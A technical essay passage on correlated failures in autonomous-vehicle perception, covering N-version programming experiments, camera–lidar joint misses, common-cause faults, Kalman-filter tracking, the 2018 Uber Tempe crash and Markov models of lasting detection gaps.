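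The strongest reply to the critics came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs, which also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports the results. Its authors included Knight but also John Kelly, one of the critics.

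Redundancy reduced failures in both experiments, but by less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Among the 27 programs, a vote by three cut the average failure rate from about 700 per million inputs to about 40, whereas independent failures would have brought it to about 1. The programs in the NASA experiment were less reliable, and voting cut their rate from 6,000 per million to about 200, compared with roughly 100 under independence. This proportionally smaller gap fits the earlier arithmetic, in which correlation matters less when channels are less reliable.

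These were student programs of at most about a thousand lines, so the exact ratios probably do not carry over to a car, but anyone who assumes that a car's redundant parts fail independently still has to justify it. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can justify that assumption at the very low failure rates that critical systems need. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs cheap to write. Versions written by one language model seem even less likely to fail independently than versions written by 27 students.

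### Shared errors in small image networks

A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so developers can try to make two networks behave differently by training them on different examples. Gottschalk and colleagues tested this on handwritten letters and on small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained pairs of networks, varying whether the two had the same training images, the same architecture and the same method of setting their initial weights. They ran every combination ten times.

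When the two networks had the same training images, the correlation between their errors was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. Training the networks on separate images reduced the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.65, but also lowered their accuracy on the photographs from 72% to 66%. For letters, these correlations mean that when one network was wrong, the other was also wrong about 74% of the time with shared training images and 62% with separate ones.

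The correlation was close to 1 for the images that the networks classified most confidently. When one network was confidently wrong, the other almost always was too. Some of these images may be ambiguous or wrongly labelled, but a car could not detect this kind of error by checking whether its channels disagree or report low confidence.

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to make the networks' errors less correlated by adding a training penalty that discouraged each network from repeating the other's wrong answers. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, to over 94%. A very strong penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but the average accuracy of the individual networks fell from 91% to 72%. With five networks, a strong penalty left one of them with 39% accuracy. Another penalty, aimed directly at the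 correlation, made it negative but improved the combined result less. Correlation can fall simply because a network makes many additional mistakes of its own.

Giving the networks different views worked better. Gottschalk and colleagues rotated three-dimensional versions of handwritten digits and showed each of five networks a flat image from a different angle. Without any penalty, the average correlation was about 0.24. Each network was only 70% to 82% accurate, but at least one of the five was right 97% of the time. Five networks that all saw the same letters were each 91% accurate, yet at least one was right only 96% of the time. The comparison is loose because letters and digits are different tasks, but it supports using different sensors over training several networks on one sensor's data. The five networks with different views were all wrong at the same time in about 3% of cases, roughly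 30 times as often as independent networks would have been.

Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar. The images are tiny, and the networks only have to classify them. In most of the tests, the networks are wrong on 9% to 34% of the images, a far higher error rate than a safety-critical channel could have. Two projections of one digit also have more in common than a photograph and a laser scan.

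### A camera and a lidar looking at the same objects

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) provide a much closer test in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera-only detector, StreamPETR, and a lidar-only detector, TransFusion-L, on the same recordings from nuScenes, a public collection of urban driving data. For each of 187,544 labelled objects, they recorded whether both detectors, only one or neither found it. A detection counted if its confidence was at least 0.3 and its box on the ground overlapped the labelled box by more than 30% (the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover).

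| Objects | Neither found it | Lidar only | Camera only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.2% | 22.4% | 8.6% | 37.8% |
| Cars | 23.0% | 19.6% | 5.3% | 52.1% |
| Trucks | 26.4% | 24.2% | 2.9% | 46.5% |
| Pedestrians | 37.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 28.4% |
| Bicycles | 46.0% | 18.5% | 14.2% | 21.3% |
| Traffic cones | 38.7% | 14.3% | 16.8% | 30.2% |
| 0–10 m away | 5.2% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 70.9% |
| 10–30 m | 19.7% | 22.8% | 11.3% | 46.2% |
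| 30–50 m | 35.2% | 26.9% | 7.7% | 30.2% |
| Over 50 m | 58.3% | 18.8% | 3.8% | 19.1% |

The camera and lidar complement each other. The camera is most useful for small objects such as traffic cones, which reflect few laser pulses but cover enough pixels to be recognised. Cao and colleagues found that the camera contributes most at 10 to 30 m, a range in which designers usually trust the lidar more. The share of objects the camera finds is 7 percentage points lower than the lidar's in front of the car and 20 points lower behind it, possibly because the rear camera has a wider lens. The pair can therefore provide good redundancy ahead of the car but much less behind it.

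Cao and colleagues did not test for independence, but their figures are enough to calculate it. Within 10 m, the camera missed 13.5% + 5.2% = 18.7% of the objects and the lidar missed 10.4% + 5.2% = 15.6%. If the misses were independent, both would have missed 2.9%. They actually missed 5.2%. The same calculation for each distance gives:

| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both, if independent | Both, measured | Dependence ratio (c) | Correlation (ρ) |
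|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 1.8 | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 1.3 | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 1.2 | 0.51 |

Distance makes objects harder to detect for both sensors, as fog did in the earlier example. But within every distance band, the sensors share more misses than independence predicts, so distance cannot be the only cause unless it has a large effect even inside each band. Cao and colleagues also trained a model to predict the outcome for each object from properties such as its distance, size, class and number of lidar points. Of the four outcomes, the model most reliably identified "neither", meaning that both sensors missed the object. Joint misses follow a pattern, and they often involve small, distant objects with few lidar points.

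### What the camera and lidar figures mean for safety

These figures are encouraging for a designer deciding whether to add a second sensor. Within 10 m, the lidar found 72% of the objects the camera missed, and the camera found 67% of those the lidar missed. The benefit shrinks quickly with distance. At 10 to 30 m, where the braking car in the earlier example must detect the pedestrian, the lidar found 54% of the camera's misses, but the camera found only 36% of the lidar's.

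Whether multiplying miss probabilities can justify a very low failure rate depends on how the dependence between channels changes as the detectors improve. Suppose each channel's miss probability falls to 10⁻⁴. If c stays at 1.8, both channels miss with probability 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, which the product rule underestimates by less than a factor of two. If ρ stays at 0.16 instead, the joint probability is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 900 times higher. Both assumptions fit the measurement within 10 m equally well.

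From the farthest distance band to the nearest, ρ falls from 0.51 to 0.16 while c rises from 1.2 to 1.8. The low values of c at long range are not reassuring, because the camera misses 77% of objects there and c therefore cannot exceed 1.3. Comparing distances is also a poor way to predict how c would change with better detectors. The 27 programs are probably a better guide to dependence at low error rates, even though they were not perception systems. Their average failure rate was 0.0007 and their dependence ratio was about 36, so assuming that c will stay near 2 seems optimistic.

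A "miss" in this data also doesn't necessarily mean a missed hazard, because many of the lidar's misses are probably pedestrians that it detected slightly out of place or with low confidence. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters, 2024) reported that TransFusion-L found 85% of pedestrians in the same nuScenes data, compared with 49% in Cao and colleagues' figures. Kuznietsov and colleagues accepted any detection whose centre was within 2 m of the pedestrian, and they used a lower confidence threshold. Under the 30% overlap rule, a box 0.7 m square counts as a miss if it is about 40 cm off to one side, which would rarely change what the car should do.

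It is unclear whether this measurement makes the sensors look more or less dependent than they are. Counting misplaced boxes as misses may add errors that the sensors do not share, because cameras tend to misjudge distance and lidar does not. But the data also include objects largely hidden behind others, which no sensor on the car could see well, and these increase the joint misses. Both detectors also learned from the same labelled recordings. A carmaker that collected separate data for each channel might have fewer joint misses, as the letter and photograph experiments suggest.

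The numbers are also limited as a guide to a car on the road because they come from research detectors tested against every labelled object, whether or not it was in the car's path. Cao and colleagues scored each frame separately, so their data do not show how long a joint miss lasts, and the same parked car can count many times. They repeated parts of the analysis on the KITTI and Waymo datasets and again found that the camera alone detected a larger share of pedestrians than of cars. They did not publish the joint misses for those datasets, so the calculation above uses only nuScenes.

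### Shared ghosts

There is less evidence about ghosts (false detections), but a second sensor removes many of them. *VaLID* (Vats, Nizam and Davis, 2024) used camera detections to check vehicles reported by two lidar detectors on KITTI. A small network decided whether to keep each lidar box. On average, the check removed 63.9% of the false detections.

In one of the harder tests, the check reduced false detections from 1,848 to 599 but also discarded 215 of 5,425 correct ones, or about 4%. This is the trade-off described earlier for two channels that must agree. Vats and colleagues trained the network to avoid discarding real vehicles, so it probably kept some of the remaining ghosts because of that training, not because the camera had made the same mistake. Their count of false detections also includes badly placed boxes around real cars.

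### Weather and the missing radar measurements

In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several parts fail together. Weather is the most obvious candidate, but these measurements contain little evidence of its effect. Kuznietsov and colleagues compared three camera detectors and three lidar detectors and found that weather had little effect on how many pedestrians they missed. But the recordings come from Boston and Singapore, and the analysis provides little evidence about dense fog or snow. Cao and colleagues left weather out because nuScenes labels it only for a whole scene, so the label cannot explain why a detector found one pedestrian in the rain and missed the next.

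Radar should help most in these conditions, but there seems to be no comparable count of objects missed by both radar and another sensor. The nearest evidence concerns overall performance. According to *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025), the top 67 detection methods on the nuScenes leaderboard all used lidar and outperformed the best camera-radar method. Radar produces very few points per object. Even if its errors are nearly independent of the camera's, a radar that often misses pedestrians does little to reduce the probability that both sensors miss the same one.

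Weather also affects radar to some extent. Possenti and colleagues list contamination as a fault of cameras, lidar and radar. Mud or ice can cover a lidar's window, drops can obscure a camera lens, and water or dirt on a radar's cover weakens its signal. Spray from one lorry could therefore degrade every forward-facing sensor at once, even on a clear day. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expected cameras and lidar to make different kinds of mistakes in bad weather, but that difference offers little protection when dirt blocks both sensors.

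### Hidden and unfamiliar objects

Occlusion affected all six detectors that Kuznietsov and colleagues tested, especially the camera detectors. Other factors affected camera and lidar detectors differently. The camera detectors were more likely to miss distant pedestrians, while the lidar detectors had more trouble with people who were standing, sitting or lying down than with people who were walking. Combining the sensors should therefore help with a distant pedestrian who is walking, but it helps much less with one who is half hidden, unless the sensors view the scene from different positions.

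According to Kuznietsov and colleagues, Zendel and others identified reflective and transparent objects as hazards for both cameras and lidar. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites research on physical objects designed to be invisible to both sensors.

Objects missing from the training data, such as the overturned lorry mentioned earlier, create a weakness shared by every channel. Labels can cause the same problem when all the channels are trained on the same set. If the labellers consistently leave out pedestrians seen only from the waist up, each network learns to ignore them. Testing against labels from the same people would not reveal the error, because failing to detect an unlabelled pedestrian does not count as a miss.

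### Calibration, timing and shared hardware

Possenti and colleagues' classification is most useful for causes unrelated to the scene. Their toolkit includes 94 fault routines (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar). Misalignment, wrong timing, lost data and crashed driver software can affect any type of sensor. These faults become common-cause failures when the sensors share a mounting, a data link or a computer.

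Calibration drift can be hard to notice because the sensors keep producing normal-looking data. Vibration can shift any sensor, and temperature changes can affect the calibration of lidar and radar. If a camera and a lidar share a bracket that twists by 1.5°, both will place an object 40 m ahead about 1 m too far to one side, which is enough to put a car in the wrong lane. Comparing the two sensors would not reveal the fault, because they moved together and still agree.

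Delays work in a similar way. The toolkit can deliver camera and lidar frames up to 0.8 s late. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 12 m in that time, so a pedestrian ahead would appear 12 m too far away. If only the camera is late, the car may detect the problem because the two channels give different distances. But if one overloaded data link delays both, they give the same wrong distance, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

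Sensors that fail in different ways can also produce the same error. In the toolkit, a camera whose driver software crashes keeps delivering its last good image, while a lidar in the same state delivers an empty scan. Suppose one computer runs both drivers and crashes just before a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The camera image still shows the road before the crash and the lidar scan is empty, so neither shows the pedestrian in the road. A check that data are still arriving would not catch the frozen image, but a check that successive images differ probably would.

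The classification describes possible faults but not how often they occur. Possenti and colleagues built their combined faults, such as misalignment in fog, from single faults in the literature. They note that earlier work rarely studied faults together. Their toolkit handles each sensor's data separately, so a tester who wants one cause to affect several sensors has to coordinate the faults.

It also covers only the sensors and their built-in software. A failure of the main computer or a shared power supply can disable every channel that depends on it, however different the sensors and networks are. Knight and Leveson mention a similar failure in an aircraft, which crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

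## How tracking filters absorb brief errors and mishandle long ones

A tracker compares detections from successive frames, while redundant channels compare different sensors at the same moment, but both rely on much the same assumption that errors are independent. If errors in successive frames are independent, several in a row are very unlikely, so the tracker can safely ignore one or two. If mud on a lens causes them all, a run of ten bad frames is about as likely as a run of two.

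Brief errors are common enough to make a tracker necessary. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) noted that neural detectors often lose an object from one frame to the next even when little in the scene has moved. Trackers handle these brief losses well. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020), a study of images designed to fool detectors, reports that the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware both track objects with a Kalman filter. An attacker therefore has to fool the detector in several frames to fool the whole system.

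### A tracker step by step

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *3D Multi-Object Tracking*, describe a simple tracker that later work often uses as a baseline. In every frame it goes through five steps:

1. **Predict.** The tracker moves each track forward by one frame, assuming that the object keeps its current velocity.
2. **Match.** It compares the predicted boxes with the new detections, using their overlap or the distance between their centres. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing the items in two lists, finds the best overall set of pairs. The tracker rejects any pair that fits too poorly.
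3. **Update.** For each remaining pair, the new estimate is a weighted average of the prediction and the detection.
4. **Start new tracks.** A detection without a track may be a new object or a ghost. The tracker creates a track only after the detection has found a match in several further frames.
5. **Carry forward or delete.** A track without a detection may belong to an object that has left or to one that the detector missed. The tracker keeps predicting its position for a set number of frames, then deletes it.

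In this design, a new track starts with zero velocity, so the tracker at first treats a pedestrian who is already crossing as stationary.

Trackers vary in their rules for confirming and deleting tracks. *Multi-object Detection, Tracking and Prediction in Rugged Dynamic Environments* (2023) confirms a track after three consecutive detections and deletes it after five consecutive misses. Other trackers use an M-of-N rule, which tolerates gaps. In *Multi-Object Tracking with Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a tentative track needs at least M detections in the next N frames, and deletion follows a similar rule.

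That tracker also starts a track only when the camera and lidar both detect the object. This prevents many false detections from becoming tracks, but a pedestrian whom only one sensor can detect never gets a track, however long they stand there. In Cao and colleagues' camera and lidar data, only one sensor detected the object in 34% of cases at 10 to 30 m.

### The Kalman filter

The predict and update steps usually come from the Kalman filter, which dates from 1960. Kurtz and Lin (2019), in *Kalman Filtering with Gaussian Processes Measurement Noise*, set out the standard version. It starts with two equations, one for how the object moves and one for what the detector measures:

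xₖ = F xₖ₋₁ + wₖ₋₁

zₖ = H xₖ + vₖ

xₖ is the object's true state in frame k, for example its position and velocity. The matrix F is the motion model, which adds velocity times the time step to the old position. The process noise w covers changes the model leaves out, such as sudden braking. The detection is zₖ, and the matrix H selects the parts of the state the detector measures, usually the position. The measurement noise v is the detector's error. W and V, the covariances of w and v, describe how large the two noise terms tend to be.

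The filter keeps an estimate x̂ and a covariance P, which describes how uncertain the estimate is. A minus sign marks values from before the current detection. The predict step is

x̂ₖ⁻ = F x̂ₖ₋₁

Pₖ⁻ = F Pₖ₋₁ Fᵀ + W

and the update step is

Kₖ = Pₖ⁻ Hᵀ (H Pₖ⁻ Hᵀ + V)⁻¹

x̂ₖ = x̂ₖ⁻ + Kₖ (zₖ − H x̂ₖ⁻)

Pₖ = (I − Kₖ H) Pₖ⁻

The superscripts T and −1 denote the transpose and inverse of a matrix, and I is the identity matrix. The bracketed term in the second line is the innovation, the difference between the detection and the prediction. The gain K sets how much of the innovation the filter adds to its estimate.

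Suppose the filter predicts that a car is 20 m ahead, with a variance of 1 m², and the detector places it at 21 m, with a variance of 0.25 m². The gain is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 20.8 m and its variance falls to 0.2 m². If the detector misses the car, only the predict step runs and the uncertainty grows.

These equations give the best possible estimate if the model is right and the noise is white, meaning that errors average zero and the error in one frame doesn't help predict the error in the next. Neither equation for P contains z, so the reported uncertainty shrinks at the same rate whether the detections are correct or all a metre too far to the left. The reported uncertainty depends on how many detections arrive and how accurate the designer expected them to be.

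### Nine misses in a row

The rule for deleting tracks depends on a similar assumption about misses. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, consider a car that approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h and processes ten frames a second. Its tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

Suppose the detector misses the stopped car in 10% of frames. If the frames are independent, the chance of nine misses in a row is

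0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹

Now suppose that the overall miss rate is still 10%, but each miss has an 80% chance of leading to another. The chance becomes

0.1 × 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.017

or 1.7%, about 17 million times higher. All fourteen misses have a probability of 10⁻¹⁴ in the first case and about 0.55% in the second. The average run of misses lasts 1.1 frames in the first case and 5 in the second.

Salvi and colleagues avoid assuming independence by treating every miss of a stopped car as a crash. They estimate a misperception rate of about 23% per image and assume one stopped car every 500 m, or 80 an hour. That gives an upper bound of about 18 crashes an hour, which is far too high to support a safety claim. Suppose instead that a crash requires misses in fourteen particular consecutive frames. The rate would then be about one crash in ten million hours if frames were independent, but about one an hour if each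 miss had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Their images were separate stills, so they could not measure how long misses last, which is needed to tell which figure is closest to the truth.

The count to nine also starts only once a track exists. Ramanagopal and colleagues point out that a tracker can't help if the detector never finds the object, and that finding a car ten frames after it pulls out of a driveway may be too late.

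### Averages of correlated errors

When the detector does find an object, the tracker reduces the error in its position by combining many frames. Correlation over time weakens this too. Let φ be the correlation between the position errors in one frame and the next, and let it fade as φ², φ³ and so on over longer gaps. An average of many frames, N in all, is then worth about

N × (1 − φ) ÷ (1 + φ)

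independent frames. With φ = 0.9 this is N × 0.1 ÷ 1.9, or a nineteenth of N.

Suppose a detector locates a parked car with a typical error of 0.5 m. Averaging 100 frames would cut the error to 0.05 m if the errors were independent, but only to about 0.2 m if they were correlated with φ = 0.9. Those 100 frames take ten seconds, longer than a car in traffic can usually wait. Averaging over one second, or ten frames, would cut independent errors to 0.16 m but correlated errors only to 0.43 m, so the vehicle would gain little by waiting.

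A constant bias never averages out. With the twisted bracket described earlier, the average of a thousand detections would be as far off as a single one. The speed estimate may remain accurate, because the same shift in every frame cancels out when the filter compares positions, so the track looks smooth and plausible.

Kurtz and Lin measured the errors of a program that estimates a camera's position from its colour and depth images, and found that they were strongly correlated over time. In a separate simulation with correlated noise, the standard filter followed the measurements too closely and underestimated its uncertainty. Errors in locating other road users may behave differently, but many of their likely causes, such as lighting, calibration and viewing angle, also change slowly from frame to frame.

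### How much evidence a missing detection provides

Counting misses is a crude way of asking whether the object is still there. A more careful tracker would use Bayes' rule. Suppose the detector finds a real object in 90% of frames and reports a ghost at an empty spot in 5%. It then reports nothing in 95% of frames if the spot is empty and in 10% if the object is there. One missing detection favours "no object" by

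0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5 to 1

Five independent ones multiply to 9.5⁵, or about 77,000 to 1.

If low sun hides the object for the whole half second, the five frames amount to one observation, and the evidence that the spot is empty is still about 9.5 to 1. If each miss instead has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the chance of missing a real object five times in a row is 0.1 × 0.8⁴ = 0.041. The chance of five empty reports from an empty spot is 0.95⁵ = 0.77, so the evidence is about 19 to 1.

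Accounting for the persistence of errors can reverse the tracker's decision. Suppose earlier frames made the odds 1,000 to 1 that a pedestrian was standing there. After five misses, treating the frames as independent gives odds of 77 to 1 that the spot is empty, so the tracker should delete the track. Including persistence gives odds of about 53 to 1 that the pedestrian is still there.

### Stricter confirmation and longer memory

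A designer can require more detections before the tracker confirms an object. The table shows the effect at ten frames a second for a car at 15 m/s, assuming the detector finds a real object in every frame. Random ghosts have a 5% chance of reappearing in each frame, and persistent ghosts, such as a radar echo from a wall, have an 80% chance.

| Consecutive detections required | Delay after the first | Distance covered | Random ghosts that pass | Persistent ghosts that pass |
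|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 s | 1.5 m | 1 in 20 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 3 m | 1 in 400 | 64% |
| 5 | 0.4 s | 6 m | 1 in 160,000 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.9 s | 13.5 m | 1 in 500 billion | 13% |

Requiring three detections removes nearly all random ghosts with little delay. Requiring more mostly delays the confirmation of real objects, and many persistent ghosts still get through. In the earlier example, the car had 1.1 s to spare when the pedestrian was 40 m away, enough for a 0.2 s delay. At 25 m it had only 0.12 s, and waiting for three detections would take longer than that even if the detector worked perfectly.

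Deciding when to delete a track involves the opposite compromise. *Immortal Tracker* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) counted how often a widely used tracker gave the same vehicle a new identity on the Waymo Open Dataset. Deleting tracks too early caused 2,890 of the 2,891 cases. Never deleting tracks reduced the total to 114. Carrying tracks forward for 50 frames (5 s) instead of 2 frames made these mistakes about twenty times rarer.

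This is strong evidence that short memories lose real vehicles, but it doesn't show that the longer memory would prevent crashes. The immortal tracker keeps an unmatched track internally but leaves it out of the output so that it can't count as a ghost. In one example, the detector missed a car for 13 frames (1.3 seconds). The tracker recognised the car when it reappeared, but its output omitted the car during the gap. The share of vehicles missing from the output therefore barely changed, from 33.5% to 33.4%. The longer memory can help with braking only if the planner receives the carried-forward tracks.

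If the planner uses tracks of hidden objects, it also uses the errors in those tracks. In *RobMOT* (2024), tracks of parked cars drifted away from the cars' true positions while the cars were hidden behind other objects. An error of 0.5 m/s in the estimated speed is harmless over two frames, but over five seconds it shifts a parked car's estimated position by 2.5 m, enough to place the car in the next lane or make its real position appear clear. A track can also persist after its object has gone, causing the vehicle to brake for a car that turned off several seconds ago.

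Some trackers use different deletion rules for different cases. *MOLTR* (2020) deletes moving objects after a set number of frames without an observation but keeps static ones on its map. *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024) describes SimpleTrack, which keeps a track if even a low-confidence detection matches it. This helps when fog lowers the detector's confidence, but not when the detector outputs nothing.

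### The 2018 crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's automated driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h), away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found from the system's recorded data that it had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and continued to track her until the crash.

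| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
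| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; the system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The human operator takes the steering wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

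The main fault was in how the software used an object's earlier positions. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the system stopped using them to predict the object's path whenever its classification changed. Without those positions it had no velocity for the object, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the new classification then held briefly, the system assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It assumed no goal for objects labelled "other". It could use movement to predict the path of a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

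Each wrong label was fairly brief, and the detector kept detecting an object. A tracker that kept her earlier positions would have shown the object moving steadily sideways towards the car's lane, whatever its label. Because the software discarded those positions, the series of label errors led to a wrong prediction that lasted 4.4 seconds.

Another filter applied in the final second. Uber had programmed the system to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, because it was concerned that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the system would check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. This was in effect a confirmation delay, applied when there was least time for one, and the system did not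 alert the operator when it began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision entirely, and not merely to reduce the impact.

When the one-second suppression began, the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian and travelling at 19.3 m/s. If it had started braking at once within Uber's limits, and the brakes had responded instantly, it would have hit her at roughly 56 km/h instead of 63. The difference is small because Uber limited how quickly braking could increase. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the same calculation gives about 37 km/h, and the car would have taken longer to reach her, which might also have let her get clear. The 4.4 seconds lost to bad predictions would have been enough for an ordinary stop.

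Other protections also failed. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

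After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's position history when its label changed, allow for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and remove the one-second suppression. It reran the recorded data with newer software, which classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The newer software contained other changes, so the result doesn't show how much the retained history contributed. Uber also reported no increase in false hard braking, but it was then testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, which is a weak test of whether the suppression had been preventing false braking at 45 mph.

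### Filters that allow for lasting errors

Keeping the history when a label changes is a cheap remedy, because it only requires the tracker to treat the label as one more uncertain measurement. Errors in the measured position are harder to fix. One approach is to give the noise model a memory:

vₖ = φ vₖ₋₁ + ξₖ

Here each error is a fraction φ of the previous one plus a new random part ξₖ. The designer adds the detector's error v to the state, so the filter estimates it together with the object's position. Behera and Kenley (2025), in *Influence Diagrams for Robust Multi-Target Tracking*, warn that this can make the filter numerically unstable, because the filter has to invert a matrix that may be close to having no inverse. They rearranged the calculation to avoid the inversion. In simulations with two moving targets, their version had lower errors than the classical method when the noise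 was correlated, and practically the same errors when it was white.

Kurtz and Lin instead used the correlations among the last few measurements directly. In their simulation, a window of two measurements helped, and a window of five did almost as well as the full history. Both methods need to know how the noise is correlated. *Towards Consistent Batch State Estimation Using a Time-Correlated Measurement Noise Model* (2023) learns this correlation from recordings in which the true path is known, so a model learned in clear weather may be wrong in fog.

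Setting φ to 1 and removing the random part gives a bias state, a constant error for the filter to estimate. The filter can't estimate it with only one sensor, because a pedestrian at 20 m with no bias produces the same detections as one at 19 m with a bias of 1 m. It needs a second sensor that does not share the bias, or a landmark at a known position. Without either, the filter can still report more uncertainty, so the planner can leave a wider margin.

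Another remedy is to test the innovations. In a correctly specified filter, they average zero, are about as large as the filter predicts, and are uncorrelated from one frame to the next. *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics* (2026) uses this last property to detect process noise that is correlated over time, as when a car brakes steadily for several seconds. The innovations then become correlated too, and the filter learns the pattern.

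An innovation test can reveal a sudden jump in the measurements or a growing bias, but it takes time. With 25 frames (2.5 seconds) of white noise, the measured correlation between neighbouring innovations can reach about 0.4 in either direction by chance, so a test over that period can reveal only a strong pattern. The test also can't reveal a bias present from the first detection, because the track settles in the wrong place and every later detection matches it. If the detector never finds an object, there are no innovations to test.

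Better motion models reduce the drift in the estimated positions of hidden objects. *Towards Accurate State Estimation* (2025) adjusts the motion model as an object's movement changes. On the KITTI and Waymo datasets, its method tracked about as well as a filter that runs several motion models at once, and better with very distant objects and ones hidden for a long time. A second viewpoint can help more, because the tracker can then measure the object's position instead of predicting it. In *Fully Distributed Multi-View 3D Tracking in Real-Time* (2026), when one camera loses an object, observations from other cameras keep its track up to date. This works for an object behind a van only if another camera can see it.

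### Memory inside the perception network

Many newer networks, including Waymo's sensor fusion encoder, combine several frames before they output any detection. A recurrent network does this by passing some of its internal results from each frame to the next. It can learn, for example, that a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van usually comes out at the other end, a pattern that a fixed count of missed detections cannot express.

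A tracker may still apply its own rules when the detector has this memory. *DORT* (2023) is a recurrent network that detects objects with several cameras and estimates their motion, but the tracker that uses its output still deletes an object after more than two consecutive misses.

If a network bases each output on the last eight frames, two successive outputs share seven of them. Its detections will probably flicker less, but the remaining errors are likely to last longer, because a misleading frame affects eight outputs instead of one. Three consecutive detections from such a network are therefore weaker evidence of a real object than three from a detector that examines each frame separately. An engineer who switches to this network but keeps the old tracker settings may have less protection than before, even though the new network scores better.

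How long a learned memory lasts depends partly on the training data. Recordings in the Waymo Open Dataset are 20 seconds long, so Wang and colleagues could not test their tracker on longer gaps. A network trained on clips of that length has no examples of a cyclist who stays hidden behind a bus for half a minute.

Some end-to-end systems keep no explicit list of tracks, so engineers cannot set how many missed detections it takes to delete a track or check how old an estimate is. To find out how long such a system allows for a hidden pedestrian, they would have to blank out frames in a recording and see when the planned path stops avoiding the place where the pedestrian was.

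## How long perception errors last, and what they do to the vehicle

A tracker that bridges five missed frames protects the car only if misses rarely last longer than that. The detector scores developers usually publish don't measure how long misses last.

### Two detectors with the same score

Suppose two detectors watch the same stopped car for 20 seconds at ten frames a second. Detector A misses the car in every tenth frame, while detector B misses it for one continuous two-second period and finds it the rest of the time. Each finds the car in 180 of 200 frames, a recall (the share of real objects found) of 90%. A tracker can easily fill in A's single-frame misses. During B's two-second miss, a vehicle at 15 m/s travels 30 m. In the earlier example, with a pedestrian 40 m ahead, the vehicle had only 1.1 s to spare.

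Average precision, the standard benchmark score, has the same weakness. It combines recall with the share of detections that are correct, and shuffling the frames would not change it. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, compared a wide range of video detectors on average precision and the delay before they found an object. Most detectors kept their average precision while their delay rose sharply.

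### A model of errors that last

The simplest model in which errors can last is a two-state Markov chain. In each frame the detector either finds the object or misses it, and the chance of a miss depends only on what happened in the frame before. The model needs two probabilities:

- a, the chance that a miss follows a detection
- q, the chance that a miss follows another miss, called the persistence

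If a and q are equal, the frames are independent. Call an unbroken run of misses a gap. Each frame of a gap has a chance of 1 − q of being the last, so

mean length of a gap = 1 ÷ (1 − q) frames

chance that a gap lasts at least k frames = qᵏ⁻¹

Over a long period, gaps must begin as often as they end. If m is the long-run miss rate, this means that (1 − m)a = m(1 − q), and therefore

m = a ÷ (a + 1 − q)

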